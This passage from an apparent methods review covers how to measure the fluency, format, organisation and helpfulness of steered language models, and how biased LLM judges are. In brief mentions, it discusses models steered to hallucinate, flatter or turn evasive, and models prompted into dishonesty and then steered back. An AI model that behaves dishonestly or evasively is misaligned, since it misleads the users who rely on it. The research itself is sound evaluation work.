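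They compared five ways of bringing the concept into the text. For prompting, they told the model that it specialised in the concept. For fine-tuning, they trained a small set of extra weights on 400 sentences that Mistral 7B had written about it. The other three, CAA, ITI and Linear AcT, were steering methods. ITI takes its direction from a classifier that separates text about the concept from other text. Linear AcT scales and shifts the activations until they resemble those for text about the concept.

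For each combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 responses of up to 100 tokens to prompts such as "Describe a place". They sampled at temperature 1.0 with no repetition penalty, but used nucleus sampling with a top-p of only 0.6. Restricting the choice to the most likely tokens probably made loops more common than under full sampling.

OLMo 2 32B Instruct rated the responses from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and instruction following, and its fluency ratings agreed fairly well with human ones. It gave each score before explaining it, which matched the human ratings more closely than explaining first. Wu and colleagues had found it more helpful for GPT-4o-mini to explain first, so the better order may depend on the judge.

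Eight models under six conditions, including no intervention, give 48 average scores. Macocco and colleagues ranked these averages by each measure and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way. Perplexity is meant to measure disfluency, so its correlation with judged fluency should be close to −1, but it was 0. The type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81, by far the best of the measures that take little compute.

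Low-perplexity outputs included both fluent text and loops, and high-perplexity outputs were often well written. For example, a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, asked to describe a sound with socks as the target concept, wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but hard to predict.

Despite the correlation of 0, perplexity might still be related to fluency within a single model. The instruction-tuned models wrote shorter texts with a richer vocabulary, which raised their perplexity, and they were also the most fluent. These differences between models could have offset a tendency for perplexity to rise as one model's text gets worse. Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models, though not for judging individual texts. Their own result gives little support for this, because the correlation of 0 was between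 averages for different models and methods.

### Why the type-token ratio may miss subtler damage

The correlation of 0.81 is strong evidence that word variety detects severe repetition. It says much less about small losses of fluency, because a few badly looping methods can determine most of a correlation. In this invented example, settings A to D loop and settings E to H do not:

| Setting | Judged fluency | Type-token ratio |
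| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| E | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| F | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| G | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| H | 1.9 | 0.69 |

The rank correlation is 0.76 over all eight settings but −1 among the four that do not loop, so a developer who chose among those four by type-token ratio would pick the least fluent. Real data would rarely be this extreme, but a developer choosing a steering strength has usually ruled out the looping settings already and is comparing settings like E to H.

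Averages also do not show how much individual responses vary. A method with a low average ratio may tend to produce bad writing, but a particular response with a low ratio is not necessarily bad.

Text length may also explain part of the correlation, because it affects the ratio and the instruction-tuned models wrote shorter, more fluent texts. Computing the ratio over a fixed window would reduce this problem.

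The most basic limitation of the type-token ratio is that it ignores word order, so shuffling the words of an answer doesn't change its ratio. Missing articles, wrong verb endings and clumsy phrasing also have little effect on it. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage than repeating the target concept.

### Fluency scores and coherence scores

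A judge can notice grammar and phrasing errors that these calculations miss, if its prompt covers them. Macocco and colleagues adapted their fluency prompt from AxBench. A response gets 0 if it is highly unnatural (for instance, incomprehensible or repetitive), 1 if it has noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 if it is fluent and almost perfect. The judge does not see the user's question and must ignore relevance, completeness and information content. The score includes repetition, so a drop could come from loops or bad grammar.

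Many steering papers use a coherence score from 0 to 100 instead. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) takes its score from the persona vectors work of Chen and colleagues, which steers models towards character traits. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) prints a very similar scoring prompt in full. A score of 0 means the text makes no sense and is not even valid English, and 50 means it is somewhat confused and rambling. To score 100, the answer must show that the model clearly understood the question and contain no hallucinations or other signs of confusion.

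The prompt also tells the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct, and states that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. A hallucination is an invented and usually false claim, so the judge has to penalise some false statements and ignore others, with no rule for telling them apart. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses the same combination of instructions.

For example, a user asks how to soft-boil an egg, and a model steered towards the Eiffel Tower answers: "Hold the egg over the railing on the second floor of the Eiffel Tower. The wind there is warm enough to cook it in six minutes." The grammar is correct and the wording is natural, so the fluency score should be 2. A coherence judge might give it 50, because the answer invents a fact and seems confused about how to cook an egg. If weaker steering then produced a normal recipe, coherence could rise to 100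 while fluency stayed at 2. Reporting only coherence would suggest that the writing had improved, when in fact the answer had become more useful.

Other papers have changed the wording of the coherence prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) no longer requires an answer to be free of hallucinations to get the top mark, and tells the judge to ignore factual accuracy. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) also removes the requirement to understand the question. *Model vs. User* (2026) instead broadens the prompt to cover organisation, repetition and failure to respond in a single score.

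| Prompt | Scale | Requirements for the top mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Macocco and colleagues, fluency | 0–2 | Fluent and almost perfect |
| *Conditional misalignment* | 0–100 | Clear understanding of the question, no hallucinations or other confusion |
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | 0–100 | Fully coherent, clear understanding of the question, no confusion |
| *Beyond Linear Steering* | 0–100 | No signs of confusion |
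| *Model vs. User* | 1–100 | Highly coherent and fluent, with excellent grammar and organisation |

A coherence score of 80 can therefore mean different things in different papers. Dividing it by 50 does not convert it to a fluency score, because the middle of the coherence scale describes rambling, while the middle of the fluency scale describes awkward phrasing.

Small details of the prompt also matter. The judge in *Beyond Linear Steering* has to rate coherence in the context of the question, but its prompt contains only the model's answer, so in practice the score is closer to fluency. Heyman and Vandeputte had to change their original prompt, which required proper English, when they steered models to answer in other languages. A judge following the original could have given a perfect French answer a very low score.

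Heyman and Vandeputte's results also give some idea of how strictly judges apply the rule on hallucinations. One of their three test traits was hallucination, so if the judge followed the prompt literally, successful steering should have lowered coherence. Their best method on Llama 3.1 8B reached an average trait score of 99.2 out of 100 at a coherence of 80. Because that average covers only three traits, the hallucination score must have been at least 97.6. Answers full of invented facts could therefore still average about 80 for coherence, although the judge may have deducted up to 20 points for them.

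Prompting also suggests that coherence measures more than fluency. When Heyman and Vandeputte added format instructions to the prompt, average coherence fell by 2 to 9 points in four unsteered models. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that prompting for a concept reduced fluency by less than 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 2. This is weak evidence because the two studies used different tasks and models, but the coherence judge may have treated some of the requested formats as signs of confusion.

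The 0 to 2 scale has the opposite weakness of being coarse. An unsteered model often scores 2 on nearly every prompt, and a slightly awkward steered answer may also get a 2. *Beyond Linear Steering* gets finer scores from a judge by averaging the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned it. If a judge gave a probability of 0.7 to a score of 2 and 0.3 to a score of 1, the result would be 1.7. The same calculation could work for fluency, provided the judge gives its score before any explanation and the software can read the judge's token probabilities.

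### Recommended measures

The main measure should be a fluency score from 0 to 2, given by a judge that sees only the response. The report should include the exact prompt, the share of responses at each score, and the average with and without the collapsed responses, so readers can see whether a few loops account for the whole loss of fluency.

Before using the judge, the experimenter should check that it can detect small faults. One way is to take 100 good unsteered responses, make a copy of each with a few articles removed and some neighbouring words swapped, and have the judge score both versions. If only 30 of the damaged copies score lower than their originals, a finding of no fluency loss is very weak evidence that steering left fluency intact.

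The type-token ratio in a fixed window and the repeated n-gram fraction should accompany the judge's score to show how much of any loss of fluency comes from repetition. Comparing word classes can add a little more information. Macocco and colleagues measure how far the mix of nouns, verbs and other classes shifts from the unsteered model's. A large shift could come from broken grammar or a harmless change of style, so it is mainly a reason to read the responses.

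Perplexity is most useful for finding unusual responses. Very low values often indicate loops, and very high values may indicate gibberish or original writing. The cutoffs for flagging responses at either extreme can come from unsteered responses, like the thresholds for collapse. Anyone who reports an average should also give the median, name the scoring model, and state whether it saw the prompt.

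A coherence score from 0 to 100 is worth adding when the results must be comparable with earlier steering papers. It should go in a separate column, alongside the rubric's wording for a score of 100, because a model can lose coherence points even when every sentence is well written.

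## Measuring structure and format

An answer can be fluent and still ignore the format the user asked for, give its steps in the wrong order, or run on until the software cuts it off. Simple programs can check required formats, length and whether the answer ended on its own, but judging how well the content is organised takes a human or an LLM judge.

In an invented example, a user asks for numbered steps to change a bicycle inner tube, and the steering vector is meant to make the model more cheerful.

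| Version | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 1. Take the wheel off the bike. 2. Lever one side of the tyre over the rim and pull out the old tube. 3. Put in the new tube and push the tyre back over the rim. 4. Pump up the tube and refit the wheel. |
| Steered | Changing a tube is a lovely way to spend an afternoon. You will soon be pumping up the new tube, which goes in once one side of the tyre is off the rim. The wheel has to come off the bike before that, and riding away afterwards feels wonderful. |

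Every sentence of the steered answer is grammatical and natural, but the answer is much harder to follow.

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency, 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Numbered items | 4 | 0 |
| Words | 42 | 49 |
| Ended on its own | Yes | Yes |
| Steps in a workable order | Yes | No |
| Missing steps | None | Removing the old tube, pushing the tyre back, refitting the wheel |

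Yang and colleagues' relevance score would probably miss the damage too, because their judge rates only whether the response is on topic, not whether it is coherent.

Format and organisation need separate scores because an output can satisfy one without the other. Numbering the three steered sentences would satisfy the user's format, but the steps would still be out of order. A clear paragraph with all the steps in sequence would be well organised but in the wrong format.

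### Required formats

The simplest check is whether a standard parser accepts the output. Suppose the task is to give the weather in Oslo as JSON, a data format that other programs can read. The answer `{"city": "Oslo", "temperature": 14} What a lovely day!` fails because of the extra sentence. `{"city": "Oslo", "temperature": "lovely"}` parses, but the temperature should be a number. A good check therefore parses the whole response, then tests for the required fields and value types. A parser can check code too, although code that parses may still do the wrong thing.

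For other formats, many researchers use IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes it as 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check. A prompt might require an answer in lower case, with exactly three bullet points, or without commas.

The strict prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the response, exactly as written, satisfies every constraint. The instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints satisfied across all prompts. If ten prompts have two constraints each and the model satisfies 16 of the 20, the instruction-level score is 80%. The prompt-level score is 60% if the four failures fall on four different prompts, and 80% if they fall on two.

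IFEval also has a loose version, which repeats the checks after removing the first line, the last line or the asterisks used for bold and italic text. Comparing the two can help explain a failure. For example, a steered model that fails the strict check but passes the loose one may only have added a cheerful opening line, though that would still break a program that reads the output directly.

Passing a format check is weak evidence that an answer is good. A model that writes "carrot carrot carrot" satisfies a request for lower case and no commas. Some responses also pass by accident. Heyman and Vandeputte found that four unsteered models produced a format the prompt had not asked for at rates from 6.8% to 11.9%. Removing five constraint types that take a setting, such as the number of sections, lowered the rates to between 1.6% and 7.1%. A steered model that scores 10% may therefore not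 be following the format instructions at all.

The target effect can also cause failures. A model steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge will tend to capitalise the name, which breaks a request for lower case even if the model can still follow other formats. Reporting the pass rate for each constraint type shows which types fail most, but with 541 prompts and 25 types, each type has only about 22 prompts on average if every prompt has one constraint. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) lists much larger sets for its steering tests, including 409 prompts for JSON, 454 for lower case and 1,297 for length.

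The steered and unsteered models need identical prompts, because rewording a prompt can change the score. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* rewrote the IFEval prompts to separate the task from the format instructions, since its method steers only on the tokens of those instructions. The rewriting alone lowered an unsteered baseline's accuracy scores by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

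### IFEval results under steering

Yang and colleagues ran IFEval with 50 steering concepts and 20 prompts for each, which gives 1,000 responses at every steering strength. They allowed each response up to 1,024 tokens, eight times the limit for their judged responses, and used the strict prompt-level score. They published the results as graphs, without a table of values.

Yang and colleagues also include IFEval among the eleven measures in their average side effect, but that average doesn't show how much of the loss is in format. On Gemma 2 9B, one method had an average loss of 0.12, where 1 would mean losing the full range of every measure. That average could come from no loss on IFEval and an average loss of 0.13 on the other ten measures, or from a drop of 40 percentage points on IFEval and an average loss of 0.09 on the others. They also choose each method's steering strength by its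 scores for concept, relevance and fluency, so their procedure could select a strength at which the model breaks most required formats.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) steers models towards values such as benevolence and power. Llama 3.1 8B's overall IFEval score fell from 0.303 without steering to 0.146 at a steering weight of 8, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose slightly. If each score covers all 541 prompts, Llama's drop is far too large to be chance. But Llama's unsteered score is surprisingly low compared with the unsteered baseline in the prompt-rewriting experiment, which scored at least 74%, so the prompts or the scoring may have differed from the usual ones.

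### Layout and word classes

Most prompts don't require a particular format, so their responses can't be graded pass or fail on format. Steering may still change the layout, which a program can measure by counting headings, list items and paragraphs in the steered and unsteered responses to each prompt. In Markdown, the markup that most chatbots use, headings start with a hash sign, list items start with a number or a dash, and blank lines separate paragraphs.

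Average counts can hide changes. If steering removes a four-item list from half the answers and adds one to the other half, the average stays the same. It is better to report how many prompts lost a list and how many gained one. Sampling also changes the layout from one run to the next, and the second unsteered batch described earlier shows by how much. If 50 of 400 prompts gain or lose a list under steering, but 45 do so between the two unsteered batches, steering probably had little effect.

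Steering can change the layout of a response without making it worse. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which steers models towards values such as benevolence and power, gives an example in which a team leader called Emily wonders whether to ask Jake, who has problems at home, to work extra hours. The unsteered model wrote a paragraph of suggestions, such as flexible hours, a later deadline and a private conversation with Jake, but did not say yes or no. The model steered towards benevolence began "Emily should not ask Jake to work extra hours", followed by three bullet points. The steered answer left out the private conversation but answered the question directly.

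Steering can also change the mix of word classes, which Macocco and colleagues compare between the two arms. A language-processing program called spaCy labels every word with its part of speech (POS), and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far apart the two distributions are:

POS KL = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

Here P(t) is the share of words in class t in the unsteered text, Q(t) is the share in the steered text, and the sum runs over all classes. The result is zero if the shares are identical. In the following example, both steered texts have a POS KL of 0.055 (using natural logarithms).

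| Text | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Steered towards brief recipes: "Add large egg to the pan of water with salt" | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Collapsed: "the bridge and the bridge and golden bridge spans bridge", repeated | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

POS KL does not measure word order or meaning, so it cannot distinguish the recipe style the experimenter wanted from the other text, which is useless. Macocco and colleagues generally prefer a low value unless style is the target. In their experiments, POS KL rose with the concept score, partly because some outputs repeated the concept over and over, which gave them an abnormal mix of word classes.

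Swapping the two arms in the calculation changes the value, here to 0.058, so a report should state the order. If a class never appears in the steered text, the formula divides by zero, which adding a small number to every count avoids. Pooling all the responses in each arm also makes zero counts less likely, since a single short answer may contain no adjectives by chance.

### Length and stopping

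A model finishes an answer by producing a special end token. Recording whether each response ended with this token or hit the length limit, as recommended earlier, makes it possible to produce a breakdown like this invented example.

| How the response ended | Unsteered | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On its own, complete | 96% | 70% |
| On its own, in mid-sentence | 1% | 5% |
| At the limit, looping | 0% | 15% |
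| At the limit, not looping | 3% | 10% |

Steering raised the share of responses that reached the limit from 3% to 25%. The repetition tests identify the responses that loop, and rerunning the remaining 10% with twice the limit shows whether they were simply long. If most then finish, steering mainly affected length. If they don't, the model may have lost the ability to stop, as Phi-3.5 Mini seems to have done in the sycophancy experiment described earlier.

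Cut-off responses also distort other measures. A JSON object without its closing brace doesn't parse, so a low length limit can turn a long answer into a format failure. The average length comes out too low, because the unfinished answers would have been longer. The median is still correct as long as fewer than half of the responses reach the limit.

To compare lengths, the experimenter can divide the steered length by the unsteered length for each prompt and take the geometric mean of these ratios. If one answer doubles in length and another halves, the geometric mean is 1, whereas the arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that the answers grew. Length needs its own column in the results because LLM judges often prefer longer answers.

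Macocco and colleagues limited responses to 100 tokens, but found that allowing 300 made a negligible difference to the relative changes in their measures. This suggests that the shorter limit is adequate for measuring concept and fluency. None of their measures covers whether the model would have finished its answers.

### Judging organisation

Asking a judge to rate "structure" from 0 to 10 invites it to reward headings and bullet points. Specific questions are more useful, and the judge should see both the user's request and the response:

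- Could the user follow the steps or the argument in the order given?
- Is a necessary part missing, and if so, which?
- Do any two statements contradict each other? Quote them.
- Does the response reach an answer to the question, or does it break off or drift away?

The judge should ignore grammar, layout and mentions of the target concept, since other scores cover these. It also needs a "not applicable" option, because some answers, such as a list of synonyms, have no correct order. For the inner-tube answer, the judge should report that the steps are out of order, name the three missing ones, and find no contradiction. It should answer no to the last question, because the text skips to how good it feels to ride away before the wheel is back on the bike.

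Verdicts are easy to check by hand if the judge must supply quotations and list missing parts. The damaged-copy test for fluency judges also works here, with a different fault in each copy: two swapped steps, a missing step, an added contradiction, or a missing ending. Each kind of fault needs its own detection rate, because a judge may detect most missing endings but few swapped steps. The test should also include undamaged answers to measure how often the judge reports faults that aren't there.

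### Why a combined score is hard to interpret

Some studies combine fluency and format into a single score. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write one question about a debate topic. The prompt did not specify what kind of question, and steering pushed the model towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. A judge scored each of 200 responses from 0 to 5. A clean, natural, short question got 5, and one with a long explanation or several parts got 2. Text with no recognisable question got 0, as did text too broken to assess.

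As steering strength increased, the model asked the intended kind of question more often, but the combined score eventually fell. The decline began at lower strengths for questions about causes and evidence. Morise suggests that the unsteered model rarely asks such questions, so steering has to move it further from its normal behaviour. Moderate steering did much less harm. On Gemma 2 9B, vectors added at layer 31 produced the intended kind of question in 80 to 100% of responses, with average combined scores above 4.9. These are the best results from many settings, so they may be slightly optimistic.

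The fall at high strength could come from broken language, from fluent text in the wrong form, or from both. These invented outputs show the problem:

| Output | Fluent | A single question | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What might compulsory voting cost? | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Compulsory voting may raise turnout among younger citizens. | Yes | No | 0 or 1 |
| Voting the of compulsory voting voting | No | No | 0 |

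A developer could probably fix the second output with a clearer prompt, whereas the third calls for weaker steering or a different vector.

Separate scores avoid the ambiguity. Heyman and Vandeputte steer models towards required formats and report format accuracy and coherence in separate columns. In a second experiment, on safety, Morise also scores fluency separately, on a scale that covers only language quality.

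## Judging helpfulness without a reference answer

A request such as "Give me some ideas for starting a business" has many good answers, so a program cannot check a response against a single correct one, as it could with a sum. Steering is also meant to make the answer differ from the unsteered one, so the experimenter has to separate the intended change from any loss of helpfulness.

### Similarity to the unsteered answer

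Similarity to the unsteered answer is a poor measure of a steered answer's helpfulness, because the score falls when steering works and is higher when the steered model copies the unsteered model's mistakes.

Suppose a user asks how to make mashed potato from cubed potatoes, and the vector is meant to make the model more cheerful. The unsteered model answers "Boil the potatoes for five minutes, then mash them", but the cubes need about fifteen minutes. The table shows four possible steered answers and the share of each answer's words that also occur in the unsteered answer.

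| Steered answer | Shared words | Cheerful | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boil the potatoes for five minutes, then mash them. | 100% | No | No |
| Boil the potatoes for fifteen minutes, then mash them. | 89% | No | Yes |
| Boil the potatoes for fifty minutes, then mash them. | 89% | No | No |
| Give your lovely potatoes fifteen happy minutes in boiling water, then mash away! | 31% | Yes | Yes |

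The only answer that is both cheerful and correct scores lowest. Comparing meanings instead of words would be fairer to the last answer, but would probably still give the other three nearly the same score, because they differ in only one number.

Similarity makes more sense when the reference shows the behaviour that steering is supposed to produce. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to make models dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo this by steering. They compared the steered answers with the same model's unsteered answers under a benign system prompt. A rise in similarity is then a sign that steering worked, although this measure would also reward copying any errors in the reference answers. Most steering experiments have no such reference answers. Similarity to the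 unsteered output is still useful for choosing which pairs of outputs to read, since steering changed the least similar pairs most.

### On-topic answers that do not help

Many steering studies measure relevance instead of helpfulness. Wu and colleagues prompt their judge to rate relevance by topic alone, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". The earlier soft-boiled egg recipe, with its twenty-minute cooking time, would therefore get full marks for both fluency and relevance.

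Macocco and colleagues include a measure of relevance that takes less compute, the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the response. This measure has the same weakness, and a response that just repeated the question would score close to the maximum.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of long conversations, uses GPT-5 to score responses separately for quality and for staying on topic. One of GPT-5's comments describes a response that "stays focused on the user's issue but misdiagnoses the root cause" and supplies flawed code. That response would score well if it were judged only on staying on topic.

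A relevance score can be wrong. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a strongly steered Gemma 2 9B responds to a question about natural selection with a passage about laughter and picnics. The response is labeled irrelevant in its heading but has a relevance score of 2. All three scores match those of the previous example, so the 2 may be a copying error rather than the judge's actual score.

Truthfulness scores also can't replace helpfulness scores. Under the truthfulness rubric in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), answers get high marks for expressing appropriate uncertainty, and judges must not penalise them for being brief or cautious. This is sensible for detecting falsehoods, but an answer like "I'm not sure how long to boil the egg" would score well without helping the user. A steering vector that made a model evasive could therefore raise its truthfulness score while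 making it less useful.

### Four ways to judge helpfulness

| Procedure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute score for each response | The average size of a loss | Small losses, if most responses get the same score |
| Side-by-side preference | Which of two responses is better, even when they are close | How much better it is |
| Checklist written for each prompt | Which parts of the request the response fulfils | Faults that nobody anticipated |
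| Tasks with known answers | Loss of accuracy on those tasks | Whether open-ended advice is good |

In absolute scoring, the judge sees one request and one response and scores the response, for example from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. Subtracting the two scores for each prompt gives the paired differences described earlier. The method is simple and the order of the responses cannot matter, but the scores may be too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, and 67% of response pairs tied.

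In a side-by-side comparison, the judge sees both responses and picks the better one. *SCAN* (2025) describes this as usually more reliable than absolute scoring, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing fourteen steering strengths and the unsteered model with one another takes 105 comparisons per prompt, but to measure side effects it is enough to compare each strength with the unsteered model, which takes 14.

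Researchers disagree about whether to trust absolute scores or side-by-side comparisons. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested both on 7,000 pairs with GPT-5 and found that side-by-side judging recovered differences that absolute scores had hidden. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that side-by-side judging can also produce differences that aren't real. The average scores of two sets of responses differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, neither of which was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when they saw the responses together, and their choices were often unstable. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as wordiness or a confident tone, changed side-by-side verdicts more often than absolute ones. When two responses were equally good by design, judges tended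 to pick a winner in side-by-side comparisons but often gave both the same absolute score.

These results are compatible if side-by-side judging is more sensitive both to small differences in quality and to differences that should not matter. The second unsteered batch recommended earlier is a useful check on this. If the judge picks a winner in 80% of pairs where both answers are unsteered, its verdict on any single pair means very little, although each batch should still get about half the wins.

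Herbster and colleagues use both methods. Their judge scores the target trait and coherence separately from 0 to 100. It then picks the better response in a tournament between five steering strengths and the two unsteered baselines, which produces Elo ratings. The tournament ranked the strengths in the same order as the scores, so the order does not depend on the scoring scale, but it could still depend on the judge because the same model did both the scoring and the comparisons.

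A checklist turns a vague question about quality into several specific ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental coach, notes that some health evaluations already have models grade responses against criteria written by experts. Suppose a user in Ohio has $2,000 and free weekends, and asks for three business ideas. The checklist could be:

- Does the response give three different ideas?
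- Could the user start each one with $2,000?
- Could the user run each one at weekends, in Ohio?
- Does each idea come with a first step?
- Does the response contain any other serious error? Quote it.

The score is the share of items on which the response does well. The experimenter should write the list before seeing any outputs, because someone who has read the steered answers may add items that target their faults or leave out items they would fail. The experimenter should still try the list on the tuning prompts and fix any gaps before the test begins. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about early literacy, lacked some valid answers in its answer lists during development, which its researchers discovered because many models kept giving a correct synonym that was not listed. A checklist can have similar gaps. The last item above lets the judge report problems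 that the experimenter did not foresee, but only if the judge notices them.

Tasks with known answers help check the other methods. Yang and colleagues report both relevance and accuracy on several such tasks, including MATH (mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that tempt people to repeat misconceptions). If judged helpfulness stays level while accuracy on MATH falls by ten points, the judge may be missing errors in the open-ended answers too. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the open-ended answers are still helpful, because a steered model that still solves equations may give poor business advice.

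Correctness is easier to judge with a reference answer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o judged each response against both a correct and an incorrect answer. In a sample of 235 responses, it agreed with one human rater on 90% and with another on 86%.

Reference answers can be incomplete, however. In one test in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging against reference answers was too lenient on 5 of 624 answers and too strict on 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. This could distort a steering comparison. A model steered towards the Eiffel Tower might answer "the city of the Eiffel Tower" where the reference says "Paris", and a strict judge would record lost knowledge when only the wording had changed. Giving the judge independent facts helps. On 26 answers that the references marked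 wrong but human annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

For most steering studies, it makes sense to combine a checklist for the main result, a side-by-side comparison at one or two steering strengths, and at least one known-answer task where the model has to write out its answer.

### When the target effect gets into the advice

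None of these procedures settles how to treat the target effect itself. The Eiffel Tower experiment described earlier, from Louapre's *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), included a request for business ideas. Suppose the user in Ohio gets this invented answer from the steered model:

1. Do bookkeeping for local shops. Your accounts will stand as firm as the Eiffel Tower.
2. Repair bicycles at weekends, with the Eiffel Tower on your sign.
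3. Sell souvenirs to visitors at the foot of the Eiffel Tower.

The first two ideas are usable despite the odd references, but the third is useless to someone in Ohio. The person who chose the steering vector wanted the first two references and the user did not, so whether they count as lost helpfulness depends on whose wishes the judge considers. A judge without instructions on this will apply its own standard, which may differ from one response to the next.

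The experimenter can settle the matter in the judge's instructions. One version takes the side of the user:

> Score from 0 to 10 how well the response helps the person who wrote the request. This person wants only what the request asks for. Lower the score for anything unrelated that takes up space, distracts the reader or makes the advice harder to use.

The other version accepts the target effect:

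> Score from 0 to 10 how well the response helps the person who wrote the request. The company running this service wants its responses to mention the Eiffel Tower. Do not raise or lower the score for the mentions themselves. Lower it if a mention replaces useful advice or makes the advice false or unusable.

All three ideas lose marks under the first instruction, but only the souvenir stall does under the second. If the unsteered answer scores 9 under both, and the steered answer scores 5 under the first and 7 under the second, steering lowers the score by 4 points under the first instruction. About 2 of those points come from damage to the advice, and the other 2 from mentions that are merely unwanted.

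The first instruction fits a product whose users have not asked for the concept, and any study of how much steering reduces helpfulness for them. The second fits a service where the concept is a feature, such as a museum's chatbot, and any study of whether one steering method damages answers more than another at the same concept score. Reporting both takes only one more judgment per response. Whichever instruction the experimenter uses, the judge has to apply it to every arm, including the unsteered one.

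Neither version is right for every target. If the vector makes a model less sycophantic, the steered answer may warn the user that a business plan will lose money. That warning is both the target effect and the most helpful part of the answer, so telling the judge to ignore it would hide the benefit. For traits like this, it is better to judge from the user's side, preferably with facts to check the answer against. Herbster and colleagues do this for honesty. Each of their test scenarios records the failure the model has to disclose, and a response that leaves it out counts as dishonest.

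### Biases of LLM judges

LLM judges became popular after a 2023 study using the MT-Bench benchmark reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. With a minimal prompt, they matched the human verdict in 58% to 66% of cases, and the best combination of judge and prompt reached 71%. These figures are lower partly because Soumik counts a tie as a third possible verdict, while the 2023 figure excludes ties.

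To measure bias, Soumik built pairs in which neither response deserved to win, then calculated

bias = share of verdicts for one kind of response − share for the other

A judge that always called a tie would score 0. The table shows the results for Markdown text against plain text with the same content, and for longer answers against shorter ones.

| Judge | Bias towards formatted text | Bias towards longer text |
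| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

These numbers come from older models, so they are a reason to test the judge in use but don't estimate its bias. An experimenter can test it by making a reformatted copy and a padded copy of each of about 50 unsteered answers, then having the judge compare each copy with the original.

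Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average, so easier reading probably doesn't fully explain the judges' preference. Steering can add or remove lists and headings, and a judge with this bias would score the two responses differently on helpfulness even if only the layout had changed. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step reduced its bias from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still large. A better remedy is to convert both responses to plain text before judging helpfulness, unless the user asked for a particular format. The separate structure score will record the change in layout.

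Length bias is harder to deal with. In Soumik's tests, three judges clearly preferred answers that had been lengthened to about 2.8 times the original without adding any facts. When the choice was between a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the full one in at least 88% of cases, so they could recognise a missing ending. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that length biases judges that also process images more than order does. This bias could raise the scores of steered models that have trouble stopping.

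The sample prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the judge not to let length influence the verdict, but an instruction is no guarantee. A statistical correction, which length-controlled AlpacaEval made well known in 2024, estimates what the result would be if the answers were equally long. A simple version fits

log odds that the steered answer wins = a + b × (steered length − unsteered length)

and uses a as the corrected result. Suppose a is −0.4, b is 0.005 per word, and every steered answer is 100 words longer. The log odds are then −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, a win rate of 52%. At equal length they would be −0.4, a win rate of 40%, so the steered model's apparent lead came from its longer answers. In practice, the lengths have to vary from prompt to prompt for the two numbers to be separable. The correction can also go too far, because an answer that is longer because it is more complete deserves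 its advantage. It makes sense to report both win rates and to analyse collapsed responses separately, since a loop can be very long.

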